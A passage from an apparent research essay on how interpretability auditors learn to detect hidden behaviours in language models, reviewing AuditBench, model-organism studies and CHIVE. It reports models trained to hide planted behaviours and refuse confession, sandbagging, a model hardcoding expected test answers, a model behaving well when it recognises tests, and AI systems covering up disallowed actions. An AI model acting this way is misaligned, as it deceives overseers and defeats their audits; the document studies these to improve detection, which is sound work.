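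*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem in a study of AI research agents. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. They ranked their proposals and gave each a probability of passing a threshold they had set in advance. Another AI agent then attempted all of the experiments, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each. The forecasts were better than a base rate but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had only the paper and the proposals, so the agents' own reading and searching gave them no detectable advantage. The study tested AI agents rather than people, but an audit team could use the same design and run a few of the experiments that nobody expects to work.

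Kanke's study also shows that a clear pass or fail can mislead. In four sets of proposals, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three experiments passed their threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference, but the fourth failed because its threshold was 8 points. An auditor who records only "right" or "wrong" could be misled in the same way, so the size of the effect is worth recording too.

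### Naming a component without an answer key

An auditor who says which component implements a behaviour can't look up the answer, and published labels are an unreliable substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. An AI agent's experiments did not consistently find that pattern. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The earlier researchers were studying one narrow task, and the label may fit that task. But an auditor graded against the label would be marked wrong for noticing that the head often behaves differently on other text.

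The answer can also depend on how researchers do the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers could reasonably make differently, and concludes that the evidence for a circuit does not hold up when those choices change. It also mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct.

An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why the feedback can be ambiguous even when researchers know everything about a system. The input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One auditor says that A alone is the circuit, another says B alone, and a third says both. They test each explanation by setting everything outside the proposed circuit to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. All three explanations pass.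 Requiring the smallest circuit rules out the third but doesn't decide between A and B.

The auditors can find out which of them is right by predicting the effect of changing a single component of the full system. If X is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, but the auditor who believes in A alone would have predicted 0. If someone sets B to 0 instead, the output again stays at 1, and the auditor who believes in B alone is wrong. Only the auditor who named both components predicts both results correctly.

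An auditor can get some feedback on a judgement about a component by using it to predict the effects of ablations. These predictions have clear answers even if the judgement doesn't. Correct predictions make the judgement more credible, but another explanation might predict the same results.

Auditors may also be able to learn when to expect a rival explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of certain groups of neurons in language models from three families, using two-step questions. Alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Auditors could learn to use this sort of cue through practice, since they can see the model's confidence before doing any ablations.

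When an auditor has no answer key, agreement from colleagues can be misleading feedback. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) studied experts who predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares how they respond. The experts were right 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of 15 experts was right in 24 of 50 cases, and the predictions they felt most confident about were right 49.3 percent of the time. Yet the experts agreed with one another so strongly that their 15 opinions were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. An expert who treated the others' agreement as feedback would have grown more confident without becoming more accurate.

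### What researchers say about their own judgement

An experiment may give a result within hours, but choosing a good research direction is much harder to practise. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah calls this ability research taste. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) explains that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah suggests asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, which gives much more feedback, though of lower quality.

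Some of the researchers who replied to Olah distrusted that substitute. Christian Szegedy, for instance, blamed most of his research errors on listening to respected mentors' criticism and said that most of his good work came from ideas everybody had dismissed at first. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be around to give advice.

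*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes slow feedback in more detail. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how closely an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features, and their scores improved. But they don't feel they learned much in the first six months about whether the tool would give them an interpretable account of any activation, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for it to do so.

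They learned more when they applied the tool to a specific task. They had predicted that a classifier built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and checking after about two weeks whether a direction shows promise, which is an attempt to make what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment kinder.

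The remedy has drawbacks, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who optimises too hard for the task may learn only its quirks. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions would do very well on a test full of admissions but miss real deception. Frequent checks may also lead people to drop ideas that need years to produce results. One reader of the post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their work would be useful for. The team grants that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, but thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

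Even successful teams disagree about how much feedback to seek along the way. According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores freely until it works out what is going on. It uses objective tasks mainly to validate the result at the end, and Lindsey is wary of focusing on them too much.

All this is testimony from researchers about how they think they learned, and neither post scores anyone's choices against their results. Olah calls the exercises a rough note. The reports of slow feedback are fairly believable, because people can count the months. Olah's impression of having better taste than before is harder to assess, since people can't easily tell a correct intuition from a faulty one. Researchers also need some conviction to keep going after failed experiments, and they can become confident in their judgement well before it is accurate.

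In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed researchers in a neighbouring field, language processing, pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better. Five researchers, most of whom had published on the topic, judged each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their results on the same 45 pairs, so some may just have been lucky.

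The task does contain usable cues. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, and it was right on 77 percent of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set. On the 45 pairs that the researchers judged, it scored 64.4 percent. Its advantage over the researchers may come partly from practice, since someone who sees the outcomes of a few research ideas a year will never see 6,000.

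### Whether a deployed model hides an aim

An auditor who decides that a deployed model has no hidden aim may never find out whether that was right. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about clinical psychologists, who may never learn for certain whether a patient has the condition they diagnosed. An auditor's feedback is also one-sided. If an auditor clears thirty models and one is later caught pursuing an aim of its own, the auditor learns about that one mistake. The other twenty-nine may be harmless, or they may not yet have had an opportunity to act.

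Auditors can learn from some real incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now helps investigate why. These investigations start after someone has caught the model, so auditors who learned only from them could get a false idea of what an undetected aim looks like.

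The cues auditors rely on may also be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who learned to spot trouble in a model's written reasoning may have less of it to read in newer models.

Test results can give an auditor misleading feedback. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. An auditor who had judged the model safe and took the 0 percent as confirmation would have learned to trust a bad judgement.

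The 8 percent also comes from a steered model, so it warrants the same caution as the fifty steered prompts. Subtracting a vector might itself cause some misbehaviour. An auditor could check this by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size and seeing whether the rate rises as much.

In an auditing game, the auditor's conclusions can be checked because the team that trained the model knows what it planted, but there may be nobody who knows the right answer for a deployed model.

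### How many scored cases it takes

Suppose an auditor claims to be right about 65 percent of the time on questions where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Most people would misjudge how many cases it takes to check this claim. In a study published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. The respondents followed their intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead.

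The calculation needs two error rates. Let us allow a 5 percent chance of crediting a guesser with skill, and ask for an 80 percent chance of recognising an auditor who really is right 65 percent of the time. If p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the auditor's true accuracy, the number of cases is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.65, the top of the fraction is 0.822 + 0.402 = 1.224. Dividing by 0.15 gives 8.16, and squaring gives 66.6, so the auditor needs 67 scored cases. The auditor has to get at least 41 right to pass.

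| Baseline | Auditor's true accuracy | Cases needed | Time at ten a day | Time at three a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 67 | 1 week | 22 years |
| 75% | 85% | 103 | 11 days | 34 years |
| 50% | 55% | 617 | 2 months | 206 years |

An auditor who predicts the results of ten ablations a day could therefore show a useful level of skill within a week. A researcher who learns how three research directions a year turned out would need more than two decades to show the same skill, and the models would have changed completely by then. In either case, a small advantage over guessing would take much longer to detect.

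These figures assume the cases are independent. Sixty-seven ablations on near copies of one prompt may amount to only a handful of independent cases, just as the 15 experts on A/B tests amounted to about two independent experts. An auditor who gets all 67 right may have had one good idea or one piece of luck.

The study by Wen and colleagues had 45 pairs, fewer than the 67 in the example. If the researchers' majority vote were truly 65 percent accurate, a test of that size would detect it only about 60 percent of the time. Still, a vote that accurate would get 22 or fewer pairs right only about 2 percent of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence against that much skill. It can't rule out a true accuracy of 55 percent.

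Checking an auditor's confidence requires more cases. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters do better. They make predictions every day and soon see the results, and when they gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. Distinguishing 70 percent accuracy from 90 percent with the same error rates takes about 20 predictions made with 90 percent confidence. An auditor who is that confident in only one of every five predictions would have to make about 100.

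## Whether practice on planted behaviours prepares auditors for real ones

Architects get slow feedback too. A school takes years to build, and the architect can't rebuild it to try another layout. In Schön's account, architects learn anyway because they do most of their experimenting in a virtual world, his term for a representation of the real situation in which a practitioner can try things out. The architect Quist's virtual world was a sketchpad. He could reshape a slope on paper in seconds, stop halfway to think, and start again if he disliked the result. Bad weather and broken machinery couldn't interrupt him, and he had a record of every move.

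These experiments are useful only as far as drawings predict buildings. A plan shows where the walls will stand but shows little about the qualities of the materials. Schön thought architects learn what their drawings leave out by going back and forth between drawings and finished buildings. An architect who had never seen one of their designs built could become fluent at drawing without learning this.

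An auditor's nearest equivalent to the sketchpad is a model in which trainers have planted a behaviour. Researchers call this a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The auditor can damage the model, load a fresh copy and try something else, then find out what the trainers planted. An auditor can do much the same with a copy of a deployed model, but nobody can supply the answer afterwards.

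### Auditing games and AuditBench

The first auditing games, described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had human players. In 2025, Marks and colleagues challenged four teams to find a model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. In another game, Taylor and colleagues found that talking to models was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the human players with AI agents.

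Sheshadri and colleagues also used an AI agent, but gave it 56 models to investigate instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. These include always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

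Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to, either by giving them examples of evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

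| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Anyone allowed ten guesses could list common chatbot faults without looking at the model, and flattery would probably be among them. The comparison with chat alone is therefore more informative than the percentages.

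None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. One of them, text completion, gives the target model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. A helper model writes many varied openings and returns all the results to the investigator. Text completion found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents, which makes sense because those models had learned about their behaviour from similar text. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stricter training against confessing. An auditor who practised mainly on models trained on documents would learn to rely on text completion, but might not learn much about hidden behaviour in general.

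Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter the model's internals: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On conversation-trained models with the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. After the stricter training, the investigator's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with an internal tool than without one.

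The clearest success for an internal tool involved a model that expresses scepticism whenever someone discusses a specific law to regulate AI. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two helper-model tools that did not examine the model's internals. This model was one of the twelve the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on a new model.

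AuditBench has two further gaps as practice for auditors. Its answer key covers behaviours but not components. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to flatter people, but they don't say which layers or directions produce the flattery, so an auditor who named a component would have nothing to check it against. The key also leaves out the original model's own quirks, which the researchers didn't remove, so an auditor might describe one correctly and be marked wrong.

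### The tool-to-agent gap

When Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools, they checked whether the tools' output contained useful information about the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check didn't help the investigator find anything. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One cause is that agents underuse the tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could use text completion without a helper, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

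Noise is another cause. Honesty steering adds a vector that should make the model more honest, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The Petri transcripts also distracted the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it spent questions on ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The transcripts did help with some behaviours. The investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with them, compared with 60 without.

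The remaining cause is that investigators can see a clue without working out what it means. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related active feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It made a similar mistake with plain text when it read Petri's summaries of a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation and took this for sycophancy.

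The three causes don't equally support the conclusion that the investigator lacked an experienced auditor's skill. Using a tool too little is certainly a lack of know-how. But a helper program supplied most of what was missing, so at least that part of the know-how can be written down and acquired without years of practice.

Noise is more like the problem Lincroft and colleagues describe, in which beginners can't tell an informative result from an artefact. A person who believed a few false confessions and then learned the truth might stop trusting honesty steering. The investigator couldn't learn this because each run started fresh. However, some tools may produce so little useful information that the best thing an expert can do is ignore them.

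Failing to understand a clue is the failure most likely to come from a lack of tacit skill, since Schön's seeing-as means recognising a new case as a version of an old one. An auditor who has caught one model cheating on tests may think of that case at once when a feature for programming formats activates. But hindsight probably exaggerates this part of the gap, because the researchers checked whether the output was informative about a behaviour they already knew. A feature for programming formats looks much more telling to someone who knows that the model cheats than to an auditor who doesn't yet know and can think of many innocent explanations for it.

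An experiment could test whether auditors fail because they lack skill or because they lack information. Researchers could show experienced auditors and beginners the same tool outputs and ask them to guess the model's behaviour. If the experienced auditors do better, the outputs contain something that practice teaches people to see. If both groups do badly, the tool probably doesn't provide enough information.

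### How well the sketchpad represents real models

An auditor learns the wrong lessons from planted behaviours if they are easier to find than real ones, and how hard they are to find seems to depend heavily on how the trainers planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. They planted each quirk in seven different ways and adjusted the training until it appeared about equally often in every version. Someone chatting with the models would therefore have noticed little difference, but the tools for examining the models' internals worked much better on some versions than others.

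Most researchers plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training on narrow data. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more realistic method, mixing the behaviour into the data for one of the model's normal training stages. The resulting models were nearly always among the two hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read on average. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 16.3 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly.

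An auditor couldn't correct for this with a simple rule, because the order of difficulty changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. For example, mixing unrelated data into the training, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, made it substantially harder to find in two of eight comparisons using activation oracles, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four. The tools also worked best when they compared the altered model with the original, which auditors of a deployed model often don't have.

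Planted behaviours can also be unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had released as test cases and found that the training had damaged some of them. One group of models, which followed a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who learned nothing by questioning it might have done better with an undamaged model that followed the same rule.

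Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models that had regained the most general ability. Across 19 models from another collection, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The models differ in other ways too, so these correlations don't prove that the damage hid the behaviour. But they make it unsafe to assume that a real behaviour must be harder to find than a planted one.

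Practice on unrepresentative models can distort an auditor's confidence even if the auditor is good at using the tools. Suppose there is an even chance that a model hides something, the auditor's method finds it with probability s if it is there, and there are no false alarms. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model is hiding something after all is

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

An auditor who thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of hiding a behaviour, and whose search then finds nothing, will lower that chance to about 12 percent if the method found 87 percent of planted behaviours in practice exercises. If the method finds only 22 percent of behaviours in real models, the chance is actually about 44 percent, and the search has taught the auditor little. These two success rates are hypothetical, but AuditBench contains differences nearly as large. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent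 of runs on one group of models, while the average over all tools on the hardest group was 22.2 percent.

All 56 models in AuditBench also have a planted behaviour, so an auditor would never practise on a model with nothing to find. Nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. This would be poor preparation for a real audit, in which a false accusation has consequences and "nothing found" may be the correct answer. Adding models with no planted behaviour and deducting points for wrong guesses would be an easy improvement.

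### Predicting behaviour nobody planted

Researchers can avoid the problem of realism by studying odd behaviours that nobody planted, but then they have no answer key. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get around this by asking auditors to predict the result of an experiment. If an auditor understands why a model did something, they should be able to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would have stopped it. Researchers can then test the prediction by making that change.

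Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to produce such cases. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in various ways to find the cause, usually making ten to fifteen edits in the cases meant for testing. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

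In one case, a user asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma got it wrong once in 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

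Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they excluded claims in between. With 30 responses, a rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. The gap between the thresholds therefore makes it unlikely that a claim counts as true or false by chance. The false claims are plausible, because each describes an edit that the investigating agent thought promising enough to try.

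A second AI agent, the predictor, read the conversation and the claim and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. In some conditions, it could also call one of three tools for reading activations, up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders. A natural-language autoencoder is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, without needing a question about it.

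The table gives three predictors' scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
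| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same with a second target model and with different numbers of tool calls. The researchers also had an AI system spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, so scepticism or lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for that tool's poor result.

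The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were towards "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

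One reason is that the descriptions hardly ever stated a cause. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 true claims about Gemma, using the passages that the predictor had selected. Only 3 of these claims (0.6 percent) had a description from the autoencoder stating that the edited part of the prompt produced the behaviour. Only 0.02 percent of all the selected descriptions stated this. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not whether they were connected. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

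In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel of a streamer called xQc, whom the user hadn't mentioned. Because the descriptions were about famous streamers, the predictor attributed the choice to xQc's fame. Gemma had actually copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. When given only the conversation, the predictor was slightly more likely than not to get this right.

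In other cases the tool helped. In one, Gemma had wrongly explained the expression "\*&a5" in some code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The predictor at first thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake. But the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimisation and never the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation. The predictor changed its mind and was right, because Gemma made the same mistake when shown the expression alone.

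### Why a lesson from planted cases may not transfer

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tools helped in games with planted behaviours. Narrow training tends to leave a concept active in the model even when nothing in the prompt is related to it. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an auditor can often discover the word by listing the concepts active as the model begins its reply and picking one that the prompt doesn't mention. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter called "max". The tools show it along with everything else in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

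An auditor who practised on secret-keeping models would get quick and accurate feedback and might become very good at spotting a concept that doesn't belong. That skill would be useful whenever someone had tampered with a model by narrow training. But in the randomNum case there was no such concept to spot, so for natural behaviour these models would be what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment.

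Practice on planted behaviours also emphasises coming up with ideas more than judging them. In AuditBench, the investigator knows nothing about the behaviour and has to find it, whereas in CHIVE, the behaviour is known and the predictor has to judge a proposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues argue that judging is the harder part for natural behaviours, because a good language model can quickly list the likely causes. They tested this on four published cases in which researchers had used natural-language autoencoders to find a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without the cause and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 60 percent of attempts.

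Four cases are not many, and they may have been unusually easy to guess. AuditBench's investigator often failed to propose the right behaviour even when it had good clues. Both findings could be right, since explaining something odd that has already happened is easier than finding out what is odd about a model. Auditors need to do both, but auditing games mostly give practice at finding out what is odd.

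Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of planting a behaviour, because CHIVE also asked a different kind of question, studied different target models, and used a much stronger AI agent. Opus 4.8 may have inferred from the conversation what Haiku 4.5 would have needed a tool to find. To test the effect of planting more directly, researchers could plant a behaviour, generate claims about prompt edits that would change it, and give those claims to the same predictor. If the tools helped with the planted behaviour but still failed on natural ones, Karvonen and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

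CHIVE's cases are not perfectly natural either, because Karvonen and colleagues kept behaviours that have a fairly concrete cause and can be switched on or off by editing the prompt. Auditors most want internal tools for questions that no prompt edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. Poor results on the easier questions are discouraging, but they don't show that the tools are useless for the harder ones.

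### What nobody has measured yet

Both studies tested AI agents, and neither measured whether an auditor gets better over a series of cases. They also left out most of what Schön would have considered practice, since neither let an agent choose a component, alter it, and be surprised by the result. CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change anything, because editing the prompt would have given them the answer, and patching or steering would have come close. That rule is sensible for a fair test of reading tools, but an auditor who can't change the model gets none of what Schön called "back-talk" from it. In AuditBench the investigator could use steering, but only with a vector and layer fixed in advance.

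The agent that investigated the cases for CHIVE worked more like Schön's practitioners. It started from something unexpected, guessed at a cause, tested the guess with an edit, and tried something else if the behaviour persisted. Its results show that on-the-spot experiments are an effective and cheap way to find out what in a prompt drives a behaviour, and a complete investigation cost about two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues note that their explanations concern behaviour and not the model's internal computation, so the agent's findings would not identify which attention head responds to the word "max".

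There seems to be no published study that follows human auditors through a series of cases involving model internals and records whether they improve. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They gave 25 people the correct answer after each audit of a research record and saw no improvement with practice, though the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

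People do learn from feedback in an easier task, picking out texts written by AI. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that when people were told whether they were right, their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each trial. People who received no feedback didn't improve. This is only weak evidence about people who read activations, because any reader can look for clues in a finished text.

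Karvonen and colleagues showed that practice with feedback can teach a language model to predict the effects of edits. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, with the answers. On new claims, it did about as well as the much stronger Opus 4.8, which hadn't had this training. In another experiment, they trained a different model on claims about Qwen, and it learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. An outsider could therefore learn the useful cues, which is mildly encouraging for human auditors. But each model in that experiment trained on 23,944 claims, and a person doing ten a day would need six and a half years to finish them.

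People may need far fewer cases than a language model, especially if they can experiment. To find out, researchers could give three groups of auditors the same number of hours. One group would practise on planted behaviours and another on natural ones, and both could patch, ablate and edit prompts freely, as long as they wrote down a prediction first. The third group would only read conversations and learn the answers. Everyone would then predict the effects of edits and ablations on natural cases they hadn't seen, without using the model. If the two hands-on groups did no better than the readers, they would have learned nothing from their experiments that they could use on a new case. If only the group that practised on natural behaviours did better, the planted behaviours used for practice would need redesigning.

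## What carries over to a new model or a new tool

The Slovakian shawl-makers in Schön's example began making worse shawls when synthetic aniline dyes replaced their homemade ones. Christopher Alexander, from whom Schön took the story, thought they had relied on noticing bad shawls, as many people can, rather than on a special gift for design. Over generations, their corrections added up to a fine pattern, but they could only spot mistakes within a pattern they knew.

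In *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a later chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön mentions the shawls again, as an example of design by a whole culture over generations. Auditors, by contrast, have worked on language models for only a few years, and both the models and the tools have changed several times since they began.

Auditors learn facts about components, such as which attention head copies a name. They also develop experimental habits and a sense of how their tools fail. A new model could make the facts useless without affecting the habits, so the evidence for each needs to be assessed separately.

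### Similar parts in different places

Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that models resemble one another inside. According to weak universality, separately trained models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently. According to strong universality, their internal representations also converge. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, but consider the evidence for the strong version fragile.

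One way to test this is to train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four models trained this way. It maps how sensitive their attention heads are to different tokens during training, and finds an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of the maps. It also describes a tension between wanting a method to reveal what models have in common and wanting it to pick up meaningful differences between them.

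Details carry over less reliably. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-14M, a tiny model, trained from different random seeds. It finds that previous-token heads, which it calls 1-back heads, emerged at roughly the same stage of training in every copy. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how the same model learns to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word fits the context. The copies improved at this task along very similar paths, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers from one copy to another.

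An auditor who knows one copy well therefore knows what to look for in another, and can expect to find similar heads there, though not in the same place. But these copies had the same architecture, so an auditor who moves to a different kind of model should expect larger differences.

Even within a single model, a circuit may not carry over to a slightly different version of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the complexity, syntax and subject matter of several tasks, and compared the 5 percent of connections that mattered most for each variant. The average overlap, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. For two circuits of equal size, this corresponds to sharing between 46 and 80 percent of their connections.

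Two circuits with an overlap of 0.46 can still fail to transfer between variants of a task. In one model, a circuit found on one variant of an entity-binding task, which requires keeping track of which things belong together, reproduced only 39 percent of the model's behaviour on another variant. That second variant's own circuit reproduced 93 percent. This pair comes from a list of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction, so it isn't typical, but an auditor who had studied only one variant would have had no warning that its circuit would transfer so poorly.

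*What, Where, and How* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't treat universality as a single yes-or-no question. In a study of models that write code, it found that the ranking of languages by how much circuitry they shared was the same across models, but the amounts differed. An auditor could learn such a ranking from one model but would have to measure the amounts again on the next. The paper also points out that a sparse autoencoder's features belong to one model only, so a feature in one model's list may have no counterpart in another's.

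### Neighbours and distances

In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued for something close to strong universality. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. If this is true, an auditor's knowledge of one model's representations should apply to later models too.

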